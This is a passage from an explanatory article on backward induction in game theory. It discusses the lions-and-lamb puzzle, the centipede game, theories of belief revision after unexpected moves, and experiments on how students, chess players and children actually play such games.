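Asheim and Thomas Brunnschweiler prove that the backward solution follows in games where everyone moves only once, if the players' beliefs about different opponents are independent. Independence means that a player learns nothing about one opponent from what another does. The proof also assumes common belief in this independence, in the players' rationality, and in their never treating any plan of their opponents as completely impossible. It works back from the last player, much as Aumann's does. Lion 2 expects lion 3 to eat regardless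 of what lion 1 did, so lion 2 declines, and lion 1 can eat safely. Without independence, the result can fail even when everyone moves only once.

For three or more lions, common knowledge of rationality justifies the backward solution under Aumann's definition of rationality. Under Stalnaker's, we must also assume that one lion's unexpected move doesn't make the lions doubt what those further back would do. The rules of the puzzle usually specify neither the definition nor this assumption, but the assumption is easy to grant when the lions have only hunger in common.

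## What to believe after a move that should not have happened

A lion that has eaten never moves again, so the others only have to consider what they can infer from its move about other lions. In many sequential games, the player who made the surprising move will move again, and it is natural to use the earlier move to predict the later one. Most doubts about backward induction come from games of that kind.

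### The centipede game

The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. The table gives a four-move version from *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002).

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops on move 1 | 1 | 0 |
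| Bob stops on move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops on move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops on move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

The total grows each time a player continues, but that player gets 1 less than by stopping if the other then stops. On move 4, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he stops. Ann would therefore get 3 by stopping on move 3 and 2 by continuing, so she stops. Bob would then get 2 by stopping on move 2 and 1 by continuing, so he stops too, and Ann stops on move 1 because she would get nothing by continuing. The backward solution is for both to stop whenever they can. Ann ends up with 1 and Bob with 0, although both would prefer any ending from move 3 onwards. In experiments, most people continue for at least a few moves.

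### The case against expecting the solution to resume

Suppose Ann continues on move 1. According to the backward solution, Bob should now stop, because Ann would stop on move 3. But the same solution told her to stop on move 1, and she didn't. Let q be the chance, in Bob's view, that she will continue again. If he continues now and plans to stop on move 4, he gets 1 if she stops and 4 if she continues, which averages

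(1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q.

This is more than the 2 he gets by stopping if q is above one third.

Ann can work this out too. If she continues on move 1 and plans to stop on move 3, she gets 3 if Bob continues and 0 if he stops. That is better than a sure 1 if she thinks he will continue with probability above one third. So a move that backward induction treats as a mistake can raise her expected payoff, provided Bob takes it for a mistake.

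Dufwenberg and Van Essen credit the economists Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny with first making this argument in the mid-1980s, though they find most of it in a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. Asheim and Brunnschweiler call it the backward induction paradox. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) asks why anyone should believe that players who have left the solution will "return to their senses" for the rest of the game.

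Binmore's objection to backward induction, described earlier, is the same argument. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, he points to another Nash equilibrium in a three-move centipede, and the four-move game above has one like it. In this equilibrium, Ann stops at once, but Bob would continue with probability 1/3 if he got a turn. Ann's expected payoff from continuing is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as from stopping, so Binmore concludes that neither choice is irrational. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because Bob should not continue if Ann is going to stop on move 3. Binmore replies that Bob can't be sure she will stop there after she has surprised him by continuing, and he considers this equilibrium more relevant to the centipede than the backward induction one.

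Selten's original chain-store game raises the problem on a larger scale, with twenty towns instead of two. In the backward solution every competitor enters and the chain always shares the market, earning $2 million a town, or $40 million in all. Suppose instead that the chain fights the first three entrants and earns nothing in their towns, that this scares off the next fourteen competitors, leaving it $5 million in each of their towns, and that it shares with the last three. It then earns 14 × 5 + 3 × 2 = $76 million. Under backward induction, the fourth competitor should still enter, because a rational chain would share. But this competitor has just watched three price wars that, under the same solution, a rational chain would never start. Asheim and Brunnschweiler cite two papers from 1982, by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a chain fights early to gain a reputation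 for toughness. In those models the competitors are slightly unsure what the chain wants, so they can learn about it from its conduct.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden applied the argument in 1989 to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under backward induction, they defect in every round. According to Asheim and Brunnschweiler, Pettit and Sugden find this implausible because a player might cooperate to signal a willingness to go on cooperating, and the two might then copy each other's moves for a while. Pettit and Sugden dispute the premise that players cannot change what others expect of them. If one cooperative move could change those expectations,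 the player might gain more in later rounds than they lose by making it.

Reny and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri question whether common knowledge of rationality can hold at every point of the tree. Suppose Ann has continued on move 1 and it is still common knowledge that both players are rational. By backward induction, Bob would then stop on move 2. Ann would have known this on move 1, so continuing was irrational, which contradicts the assumption. Some of the common knowledge must therefore no longer hold by the time Bob moves. A theory of the game has to describe what he believes instead, even if he was certain beforehand that she would stop.

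### What certainty at the start allows

Ordinary probability theory does not determine what someone should believe after an event to which they gave no chance. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, gives an example of how this can lead to doubtful reasoning. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop on move 1. He then expects the same payoff whatever he plans for move 2, so a plan to continue counts as rational. If Ann is certain that he has this plan, it is rational for her to continue. The example can be completed so that both players are rational and commonly believe that they are. But Ann's reasoning is suspect, because it relies on Bob's indifference, which comes from his certainty that she will stop, when she is about to continue. Brandenburger concludes that a model must specify what players would believe even after events they are certain will not happen.

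In Ben-Porath's *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (1992), players are certain of something if they give it probability 1. Unlike knowledge, certainty can be wrong. A player who sees a move they had given probability 0 can adopt any new belief that fits the moves so far. Ben-Porath assumes common certainty of rationality at the start of the game, meaning that everyone is rational, is certain that the others are, is certain that the others are certain, and so on. He assumes nothing about how much of this certainty remains after an unexpected move.

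In the four-move centipede, the game can then end on move 1, 2 or 3. To see how it could get past move 1, consider some explanations that Bob might give himself if Ann continues. Ben-Porath offers these:

- Ann is irrational and will toss a coin on move 3. Bob then expects 2.5 by continuing and 2 by stopping, so he continues.
- Ann is rational but thinks that Bob is irrational and will toss a coin on move 4. She then expects 3.5 from continuing on move 3 and 3 from stopping, so she will continue. Bob should therefore continue now and stop on move 4.
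- Ann is rational and thinks Bob is too, but expects him to take her for a coin-tosser. She plans to stop on move 3, so Bob should stop now.

Each explanation includes a belief that somebody is irrational, as Reny's argument implies it must. Ben-Porath thinks it is hard to show that any one explanation is clearly more plausible than the others. If Bob would respond to Ann's continuing by believing that she chooses by coin toss, and Ann expects this, both continue and Ann then stops with a payoff of 3. Neither has acted irrationally, and both were certain at the start that neither would. Brandenburger describes a similar move as a bluff. In his example Bob isn't deceived and stops, which leaves Ann worse off than if she had stopped first.

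The game cannot reach move 4, because Ann is certain from the start that Bob would stop there. Ben-Porath's general result gives the possible endings by deleting plans in rounds. The first round deletes every plan that is weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Later rounds delete any plan that is worse than some alternative whichever of the remaining plans the others follow. In the four-move game, the first round deletes Bob's plan never to stop. The second deletes Ann's plan never to stop, because she would do better, whichever of his remaining plans Bob followed, by stopping on move 1 one time in four and otherwise on move 3. No other plans are deleted, and those that remain can end the game on any of the first three moves.

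All this depends on Bob being completely surprised. Ben-Porath shows that Ann must stop at once if she is certain that Bob gave her actual move some chance, however small. If she continued, Bob would then only have to update his original beliefs. He was originally certain that she was rational, so he would still expect her to stop on move 3, and he would stop on move 2. This is why Ben-Porath's result does not contradict Aumann's centipede theorem, in which common knowledge of rationality at the points that play reaches makes the first player stop. In Aumann's sense of knowledge, a player never rules out what is actually true, so nobody can be as surprised as Bob is here.

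Ben-Porath also finds a condition that restores the backward plans. Suppose players sometimes slip when carrying out a plan, and it is common certainty that players are rational and that every slip is possible but very unlikely. If Ann continues, Bob concludes that she slipped. He remains certain that she means to stop on move 3, so he stops on move 2. He does so even if he thinks that someone who has slipped once is more likely to slip again, as long as he puts the chance of another slip below one third.

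It is reasonable to treat one odd move as a slip. But in a centipede game with a hundred moves, Ann might continue ten times in a row. If she had an independent 1 per cent chance of slipping each time, the chance of ten slips would be one in 10²⁰. Almost any other explanation would be more likely, including that she had never meant to stop.

### Looking for a reason behind the move

Battigalli and Siniscalchi assume that an unexpected move had a purpose and ask what it was. This reasoning is called forward induction because it uses a player's past moves to predict later ones. Its central idea is strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start and keep believing it as long as the observed moves are consistent with it.

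In Stalnaker's counterexample, Bob implausibly suspected that Ann might continue once and then stop. He cannot think this if he strongly believes that she is rational. By continuing, she gave up a sure 2, which makes sense only if she is trying for the ending worth 3 to each of them, so he should continue as well.

Brandenburger uses the same game to show that this argument needs a further assumption. Suppose the model contains only one kind of Ann, who expects Bob to stop. No rational Ann would then continue, so if she does, strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what Bob can believe about her. He can think that she will stop on her next turn, and the players can end up with 2 each. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using models that include every belief a player could have about the others. Bob can then always consider an Ann who expected him to continue.

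They also apply strong belief in levels. At the lowest level a player is simply rational. At the next, a player is rational and strongly believes that the others are. Each further level adds strong belief that the others have reached the level below. When a move shows that someone is not at the highest level, the observer assumes the highest level that still fits. Applied at every level, this is common strong belief in rationality. In the four-move centipede it works as follows:

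1. A rational Bob would stop on move 4, since he prefers 4 to 3.
2. If Ann is rational and still believes on move 3 that Bob is rational, she stops there.
3. If Ann continues on move 1, Bob can no longer assume that she followed the whole argument. He can still assume that she is rational and believes he is, but wrongly expected him to continue. That Ann would stop on move 3, so he stops on move 2.
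4. Ann foresees this and stops on move 1.

Bob's explanation in step 3 resembles the one in which Ann expected him to think she was choosing her moves by coin toss. Ben-Porath let Bob choose among explanations, but strong belief requires him to choose one that credits Ann with as much strategic reasoning as possible.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that common strong belief in rationality always leads to the backward path in finite games of perfect information where no player gets the same payoff at two endings. It does not always lead to the backward plans. They show this with a game of Reny's, which has the same four moves as the centipede but different payoffs:

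| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops on move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops on move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops on move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops on move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

The backward solution is again to stop at every turn. Bob stops on move 2 because he expects Ann to stop on move 3. But suppose he strongly believes she is rational. She gave up 3 by continuing on move 1, and stopping on move 3 would bring her only 2. Her move makes sense only if she hopes for the 4 at the end, which requires Bob to continue foolishly on move 4. So Bob concludes that Ann is rational but thinks he is irrational. He expects her to continue on move 3, and he plans to continue on move 2 and stop on move 4, for a payoff of 3.

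Ann still stops on move 1. Under backward induction, she stops because Bob would stop on move 2 and leave her with 1. Under strong belief, she stops because Bob would continue on move 2 and stop on move 4, so she could get at most 2. The path is the same in both cases, so checking only the path would miss the change in Bob's plan.

Strong belief therefore answers the objection by showing that players can take surprises seriously and still stay on the backward path, though it does not show that they must. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call their assumptions about belief revision rather strong, and do not claim to have found the right version of forward induction. In the centipede, Bob has to suppose that Ann made a subtle mistake about his beliefs, but it would not be irrational for him to think it more likely that she simply had not thought about move 4.

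### Why moving only once helps

Arieli and Aumann prove a version of the result for simple games, in which each player moves just once. In these games, an outcome is consistent with common strong belief in rationality exactly when it is a backward induction outcome. Their proof uses the lenient definition of rationality given earlier. Their 2013 working version announced the result for games of perfect information in general, but the published abstract limits it to simple games and to games where a player's turns can be treated as the choices of separate, independent agents. If a different agent chose for Ann on each of her turns, the agent on move 1 could blunder without giving Bob any reason to doubt the agent on move 3.

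Dufwenberg and Van Essen chose the lions' game for their experiment partly because of this result. They say that common strong belief in rationality gives the whole backward solution in simple games, including plans for points off the path. Basu and Reny's objection also loses its usual force, because a lion that has eaten makes no later choice that its error could help predict. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's published version (2023) extends this to games where each player chooses only once on any path. A player may have several possible turns, for example one after each opening move by an opponent, as long as play can reach only one of them.

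In the backward solution with four lions, lion 1 declines to eat the lamb. Suppose it eats the lamb anyway, so that lion 2 has a turn that should never have come. Under the solution, lion 2 should eat, because lion 3 would then hold back for fear of lion 4.

Lion 2 can still believe that lion 1 was rational but wrong about lion 2. Lion 1 may have thought that lion 2 would not trust lion 3 to hold back. To conclude that eating is safe, lion 2 needs to believe only that lion 3 is rational and that lion 3 believes lion 4 is rational. Lion 1's move conflicts with neither belief, so strong belief requires lion 2 to keep both. If lion 2 then eats, lion 3 needs to believe only that lion 4 is rational in order to hold back, and it can keep that belief too.

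The same holds in longer lines. When a lion eats against the solution, the others learn that a link failed somewhere in the long chain of beliefs that should have stopped it. Each later lion relies on a shorter chain, which concerns only the lions behind it. In Reny's game, by contrast, Bob needed to predict Ann herself, and her earlier move was direct evidence of what she would do next.

### When one lion's error is evidence about another

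A lion's error can still matter if it is evidence about the lions yet to move. Asheim and Brunnschweiler give the example of a three-move centipede in which three players, here called Ann, Bob and Carol, move once each, in that order. Ann and Carol always get the same payoff. If Ann stops, they get 2 each and Bob gets 0. If Bob stops, they get 1 each and he gets 3. If Carol stops, they get 4 each and Bob gets 2, and if she continues, they get 3 each and he gets 5.

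Carol should stop, so Bob should stop and so should Ann. But suppose Ann continues, and Bob, surprised, now thinks that Carol is as likely to continue as to stop. He expects 3.5 from continuing and 3 from stopping, so he continues. Common belief in rationality allows this, even if every player also takes all of the others' possible plans into account. The independence assumption introduced earlier, that a player learns nothing about one opponent from what another does, rules it out. Before he saw Ann's move, Bob was certain that Carol would stop, and under independence he remains certain.

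Independence is reasonable for the lions if lion 1 slipped or had an odd belief about lion 2. It is less reasonable if lion 1 misread the game in a way that other lions might share. The results on strong belief don't cover this last case, because they assume that everyone understands the rules and the payoffs.

Suppose lion 4 is lying in long grass. Lion 2 has seen it, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that lions 1 and 3 have both seen it too and a 5 per cent chance that both have missed it. If lion 1 has missed lion 4, it eats the lamb, as in the three-lion solution, but if it has seen lion 4, it eats only by mistake, say one time in a hundred. Before lion 1 moves, lion 2 is 95 per cent sure that lion 3 would hold back, so it plans to eat if its turn comes.

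Once lion 1 has eaten, the chance that lions 1 and 3 both missed lion 4 becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

Lion 3 will eat if it thinks it is last. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, eating is now worth only about 1.3 to lion 2 on average, so lion 2 declines and takes the sure 4. Lion 1 therefore survives its mistake, and lion 2 is right to depart from the backward-induction solution even though it understands the game perfectly.

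The result would be different if lions 1 and 3 each had a separate 5 per cent chance of missing lion 4. Lion 2 would then learn nothing about lion 3's eyesight from seeing lion 1 eat. It would still be 95 per cent sure that lion 3 would hold back, so it would eat. When the misreading is shared, lion 2 holds back with these payoffs if the misreading is more likely than a slip by a lion that counted correctly. Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared misreading is just enough to stop lion 2.

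A shared misreading also gives lion 1 a reason to bluff, so the backward induction paradox arises again, even though no lion moves twice. If lion 2 would decline to eat lion 1 for fear of lion 3, a lion 1 that has counted four can eat the lamb and pass for one that counted three. Lion 2 may suspect this, so it can't always decline. If the lions that count correctly all know that the chance of a misreading is 5 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which a lion 1 that has counted four eats the lamb one time in nineteen, and lion 2 eats lion 1 half the time. The lamb then dies with a probability of 10 per cent, twice the chance of a misreading.

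Shared preferences could have the same effect as a shared misreading. If lion 1 ate because a drought had made it mind hunger more than death, lion 3 may feel the same way and eat regardless of what lion 4 would do. Lion 2 should then fear lion 3. Dufwenberg and Van Essen's calculation of how much error the solution tolerates does not cover such cases, because it assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent.

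Experiments could test whether people treat their opponents as independent. Asheim and Brunnschweiler suggest comparing the three-player centipede with a version in which the same person makes the first and last moves. In 2022, they knew of no experiment that had done this.

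## How people play games that are solved backwards

Most experiments on backward induction have used the centipede game, where a player can have good reasons to depart from the backward-induction solution. When people continue in this game, it is hard to tell whether they failed to work backwards or did so but doubted that the other player had. Dufwenberg and Van Essen chose the lions' game to remove part of this ambiguity, because a lion makes no further choices after it eats, so no one has to predict them.

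### Lions as subjects charging a hill

The instructions did not mention lions. Every player began as a "subject" and could either stay idle or try to become "King of the Hill" by charging. A new king dethroned the previous one. As usual, the king earned $8, remaining subjects earned $4 and dethroned kings earned nothing. Some students played in a line and others in a ring, under the rules described earlier.

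164 undergraduates at the University of Alabama took part in sessions of about twenty. They worked on paper and had no practice rounds. Students in the line game didn't know their positions in advance, so each wrote down a choice for every position. In the ring game, they wrote down a choice for every round. The experimenter then formed groups at random, assigned the positions and played out each game from the written choices. Some students played a two-player game, then a three- or four-player game with new partners.

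The table shows how many students wrote the full backward plan, which means charging and staying idle in exactly the right positions.

| Players | Two-player game first? | Line game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 33 of 38 (87%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| 3 | no | 5 of 21 (24%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| 4 | no | 4 of 21 (19%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| 3 | yes | 10 of 17 (59%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| 4 | yes | 9 of 21 (43%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

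These counts come from the main results table of the 2016 working paper. One passage in its text gives 31 and 24 per cent for the three- and four-player line games without experience, but the counts work out to 24 and 19 per cent. Dufwenberg and Van Essen published the study in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2018.

Nearly everyone got the two-player line right, but most people got the three-player line wrong. A student who tossed a coin for each of three positions would write the correct plan one time in eight, and a class of 21 such students would produce five or more correct plans about 11 per cent of the time, so the result for three inexperienced players is not clearly better than chance. There is also little sign of the odd-even effect. With three players, the one at the front should always charge, but at most 7 of the 21 students planned to.

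The most common error was to stay idle in every position except the last. This error accounted for 79 of the 122 wrong plans in the larger games. The same rule gives the right answer in the two-player game, so success there does not show that a student worked backwards.

Playing the two-player game first helped. If it made no difference, an improvement as large as the one in the three-player line would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and one as large as in the four-player line about 9 per cent. Dufwenberg and Van Essen do not consider the improvement particularly strong. The shorter game may have shown students how to reason about the end of the longer one, or it may have made them more confident that others would reason well.

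Dufwenberg and Van Essen compare their results with a review by the economist Colin Camerer, who found that the median person in many kinds of game completes two steps of reasoning about what others will rule out. They also mention an experiment by Terri Kneeland in which more people managed three or four steps, but Kneeland's players chose simultaneously and did not have to analyse a game tree.

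### Whether doubt could explain the students' choices

In the three-player line without experience, 14 students planned to stay idle at the front. For each of them, at least 18 of the 20 other students planned to stay idle in position 2, so charging from the front would have earned at least $7.20 on average, compared with a sure $4 for staying idle. The 14 students may have wrongly doubted that the next player would stay idle. Someone who disliked risk strongly enough might also have chosen the $4 even knowing those odds.

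Doubt about the other players would have been more reasonable in the four-player line, even among students who had played the shorter game. Nine of them wrote the full backward plan, in which the front player stays idle for fear of the player in position 2. But that player stayed idle in 11 or 12 of the 20 other plans each of the nine could have met, so charging from the front was worth between $4.40 and $4.80 on average. A student who had solved the game and knew everyone else's plans would have done slightly better by departing from the solution.

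The last player in line doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, since nobody is left to charge after them. Yet five of the 21 students in the inexperienced three-player line planned to stay idle in that position, turning down a sure $8 for $4. They may have misunderstood the rules or been unwilling to take $8 from the sitting king.

Comparing the line and the ring gives weak evidence that doubt about the other players matters. Both games have the same backward solution, but the ring requires more confidence in the other players. For every group size, a smaller share of students wrote the backward plan in the ring than in the line. However, the differences are small, and the ring is also harder to think about because several people act at once and chance decides who becomes king.

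Asking for written plans might itself affect what people choose. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people played the same six centipede games in three ways: move by move, by writing a choice for each of their turns, and by choosing only the turn at which to stop. People stopped later when they chose only a stopping turn. In five of the six games, writing a choice for every turn did not produce significantly different results from live play.

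Hu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of options. In their model, each player expects the others to reason less far, and the least sophisticated players choose at random. Such a player ends the game on a given turn half the time when choosing between stopping and continuing, but picks the first stopping point less often when choosing among several. If this is right, written plans should have little effect on how people play the lions' game, because each lion has the same two options on paper as in live play.

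The small sums are unlikely to be the whole reason for the errors either. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, examined more than forty years of the Showcase Showdown, a part of the American television show *The Price Is Right* in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel. The game has perfect information and valuable prizes, and its contestants also depart from backward induction.

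### Why people continue in the centipede

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes how it worked. Two players take turns, with two pots of money that start at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or passes, which doubles both pots. In the four-move version, the second player gets $3.20 by taking on the last move and $1.60 by passing, so under backward induction the first player takes the 40 cents on the first move.

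Backward induction predicts that the first player in a centipede game will take the money immediately. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, this happened in only 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher payoffs. Of the 138 students, one took at every opportunity and nine never took. Most of the others became more likely to take as the pots grew, and games later in a session tended to end sooner.

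Passing on the first move is a good bet even for someone who cares only about money. The first player then gets 20 cents if the opponent takes, but can get $1.60 if the opponent passes. Passing earns more on average than taking if the opponent passes more than one time in seven. A player who understands backward induction perfectly could therefore pass because one opponent in five does not understand it.

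McKelvey and Palfrey considered a different source of doubt, the possibility that a few players are altruists who pass because both pots grow. A selfish player then has reason to pass early, hoping either to meet an altruist or to be mistaken for one. A model with a small proportion of altruists and occasional errors fitted the results well.

McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey then tested this explanation with a game in which the total never grew. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. An altruist has no reason to pass, because passing adds nothing to the total and makes the division less equal. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although they all ended early.

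This rules out altruism as the only explanation, but it does not distinguish poor reasoning from doubt about the opponent's reasoning. With these pots, passing on the first move still earns more on average if the opponent is more than about 36 per cent likely to pass. The three researchers proposed a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes mistakes, makes costly ones less often, and knows that others make them too. The model fitted both experiments, but it combines a player's own errors with that player's expectation that others will err, so the good fit does not show which of the two made a particular person pass.

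### Two groups of chess players

Chess players are practised at thinking ahead, so they should make fewer reasoning errors. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) offered chess players a six-move centipede game in which stopping at once paid $4 to the first player and $1 to the second. The pots doubled with each pass, reaching $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. Sixty-nine per cent of the first players stopped immediately.

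Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) breaks down the data from these 211 games by chess title. All 26 Grandmasters stopped at once, as did 22 of 29 International Masters and 11 of 15 Federation Masters. Just over 60 per cent of the remaining players did so, compared with 7.5 per cent of university students.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij also brought students and chess players into a laboratory to play the game ten times. An early version of *Field Centipedes* reports that chess players facing one another soon settled on stopping immediately, while students facing one another did not. When students faced chess players, the outcome predicted by backward induction was ten times as common as when students faced one another. Meeting a chess player does not teach a student to work backwards, so the increase suggests that many students could already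 follow the argument but usually doubted that their opponents would. Students may also have learned over the ten games that chess players stopped early, or thought harder against a stronger opponent.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment with the same payoffs and got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments in 2008 and paired them anonymously, with each player in a separate room. Only 4 of 102 first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among the first players did. First players who passed earned $44.85 on average, rather than the $4 they would have got by stopping.

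Neither ability nor stakes can easily explain the difference between the two studies, as both had Grandmasters playing for the same amounts. Levitt and colleagues also had their pairs play other games, but this does not explain the difference, because pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at once even less often, 1.9 per cent of the time. They suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing to a draw or to share prize money. One Grandmaster told them that he would stop against an enemy but could trust a fellow player. This helps to explain the American results, but not why the players in the earlier study behaved so differently.

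Different expectations could explain it, since a player does best to stop if nearly everyone else stops and to pass if most people pass. But the earlier data do not fully support this. In that study, 11 International and Federation Masters passed on the first move. Eight of their opponents stopped at once, leaving them with $2, and the other three Masters stopped on the third move and got $16. The 11 averaged about $5.80, more than the $4 they would have received by stopping immediately. Eleven games are too few to settle the matter, but it is not clear that stopping was the better choice even in that study.

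### Races in which the opponent does not matter

Levitt and colleagues had the same chess players play two games in which doubts about the opponent don't matter. In both, the players took turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reached 100 won $10 while the other got nothing. In one version they could add 1 to 9, and in the other 1 to 10, as in the race described earlier. A player who reaches one of the key totals can win however the opponent plays. Even a player who cares about the opponent has no reason to miss one, unless they would rather the opponent won.

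The key totals are 10, 20, 30 and so on when the largest step is 9, and 1, 12, 23 and so on when it is 10. In the first version, 57 per cent of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes after that. In the second, only 13 per cent had a player who opened with 1 and then played perfectly, and in nearly two-thirds of games nobody took control until the total was 78 or more. The two versions require almost the same reasoning, but round numbers are much easier to spot, so some players may have solved the easier version by noticing a pattern rather than by reasoning back from 100.

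Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them had the first move in the centipede, and none stopped on that move. Overall, the fifteen stopped at only 17 per cent of their opportunities, about as often as the players who solved neither race until the very end. The two who reached the last move both passed, giving up $64. That choice requires no forecast, so poor reasoning and doubt about the opponent don't explain it well. Kindness or a wish to return a favour is more likely.

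The comparison is good evidence that people who can work backwards often choose not to stop in a centipede game. It is less informative about the lions. As Levitt and colleagues acknowledge, players in a race game need to find totals from which they can win whatever the opponent does, and never have to work out the opponent's best move. A lion does have to work out the next lion's best move, so someone could be excellent at races and still fail to see the game from the next lion's position.

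The Game of 21 is a shorter race, in which players take turns adding 1 or 2 and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who keeps reaching multiples of three cannot lose. Levitt and colleagues report that in an experiment by Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler, 14 per cent of players solved the game on their first move in the first round. Their success rate was about the same as the chess players' rate in the harder race to 100, although they were not chess experts.

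Playing an easier version first made people more likely to realise that the Game of 21 had a solution, and then to find it. The chess players showed a similar effect in one direction, from the easier race to the harder one. When they had already played the race with steps up to 9, a player had control by a total of 12 in nearly 30 per cent of the races with steps up to 10, about twice as often as when they played the harder race first. Trust in the opponent is irrelevant in a race, so experience cannot help by increasing it. This makes it more likely that the students in the lions' experiment also learned something about the reasoning itself from the two-player game.

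Experience with one game may hurt play in another. About 20 per cent of pairs who had not yet played the centipede solved the harder race on the first move, compared with 6 per cent of pairs who had. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede made players think of cooperation, which made it harder to see the race as a problem to solve from the end, but fatigue could also explain the drop.

### Asking people what they expect

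The races remove doubt, but they cannot measure how much doubt people have in other games. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players directly about their doubts. 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh played a three-move centipede game for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Half played an ordinary version, in which the total payoff grew, and half played a version with a constant total. In both versions, the first player could expect to earn more by continuing if the chance that the second would continue was above one third.

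After choosing a move, each first player predicted whether the second player would continue. Each second player estimated how likely the first player was to have made each combination of choice and prediction. If the first player had continued, the second player then gave a new estimate. All players earned money for accurate answers.

Wang calls a player rational if their choice earns the most money on average given their stated beliefs. By this test, players in both versions were rational less than 100 per cent of the time, but not significantly less than 80 per cent. They also did not always believe that their opponents were rational. Players chose rationally, and believed their opponents would, more often when the total was constant. Much of the continuing in an ordinary centipede game may therefore come from players who care about the total as well as their own share, or who expect others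 to care about it.

The second players' estimates are also evidence about strong belief, the idea that people keep believing in an opponent's rationality for as long as the moves allow it. Wang found that once the first player had continued, few second players still believed both that the first player was rational and that the first player considered them rational. The theorem that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward path may therefore have little bearing on how people play the centipede game.

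Stated beliefs don't always match what people thought when they chose. Wang's players gave their beliefs after choosing, so some may have reported beliefs that justified their choice. The first players also predicted only whether the opponent would stop or continue, not how likely each was. Someone who thought the opponent 40 per cent likely to continue would have to predict a stop, but would still earn more on average by continuing. A first player who continued but predicted a stop was therefore not necessarily irrational.

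### Watching what people look at

Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues looked for evidence that people reason backwards before they choose. In an experiment they published in 2002, people bargained over money for up to three rounds on a computer that hid the payoffs. A player had to click on a payoff to see it, and the computer recorded each click. Dufwenberg and Van Essen point out that these records show how far down a game tree people look.

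Recording which payoffs players look at can clearly reveal one kind of failure, since someone who never looks at the last round's payoffs cannot have worked backwards from them, whatever they believe about the other player. The records are less conclusive about someone who does look, because a person can read a number without using it, or use it correctly and then make a generous offer out of fairness. According to Levitt and colleagues, Johnson's team concluded that people departed from the backward solution partly because of limited reasoning and partly out of concern for others. They also found that people learned, which suggests that some of the early failures came from not knowing how to approach the problem.

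A similar experiment with the lions could test whether students at the front stayed idle because they doubted the player in position 3. Those who never looked at what that player could earn could not have stayed idle for that reason.

### Why children pass

Children differ widely in how well they reason and how well they judge other people, so studying them makes it easier to see what each ability contributes. In *Why do children pass in the centipede game?*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) studied players aged 8 to 16. They distinguish children who pass because they cannot work backwards from children who can but take a calculated risk that the other player will pass too.

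The youngest children were the least likely to work backwards. Those who could do it tended to overestimate how many of their classmates could. With age, the players got better at judging others and at choosing the best response to what they expected them to do.

In their earlier working paper, *The centipede game at school*, Brocas and Carrillo (2022) found that the ability to work backwards predicted behaviour only in elementary school. Young children who could work backwards did so too readily and stopped when passing would have earned them more. From middle school onwards, students who could work backwards also understood that others might not do so, and they did not stop immediately. A younger child could therefore pass on the first move because working backwards was too hard, and an older one because they realised the other player might not do it.

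This design comes closer than most to separating children's reasoning from their doubts about other players, because it compares what they can work out with what they do. But many other things change with age, including attitudes to risk and fairness, so comparing age groups cannot show that better judgement of others alone caused the change in play. The older children tended to stop earlier than the younger ones, although not at once. Because the pots grow with every pass, average earnings fell steadily with age, despite the older children's greater skill.

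## What different wrong answers show about the reasoning

The lions' puzzle has short rules and an exact answer, but people who think about it carefully still disagree. One reason is that few people would guess the odd-even effect, which makes the lamb safe with ten lions but not with eleven. People naturally suppose that each extra lion makes eating the lamb a little more dangerous, and so makes the lamb safer.

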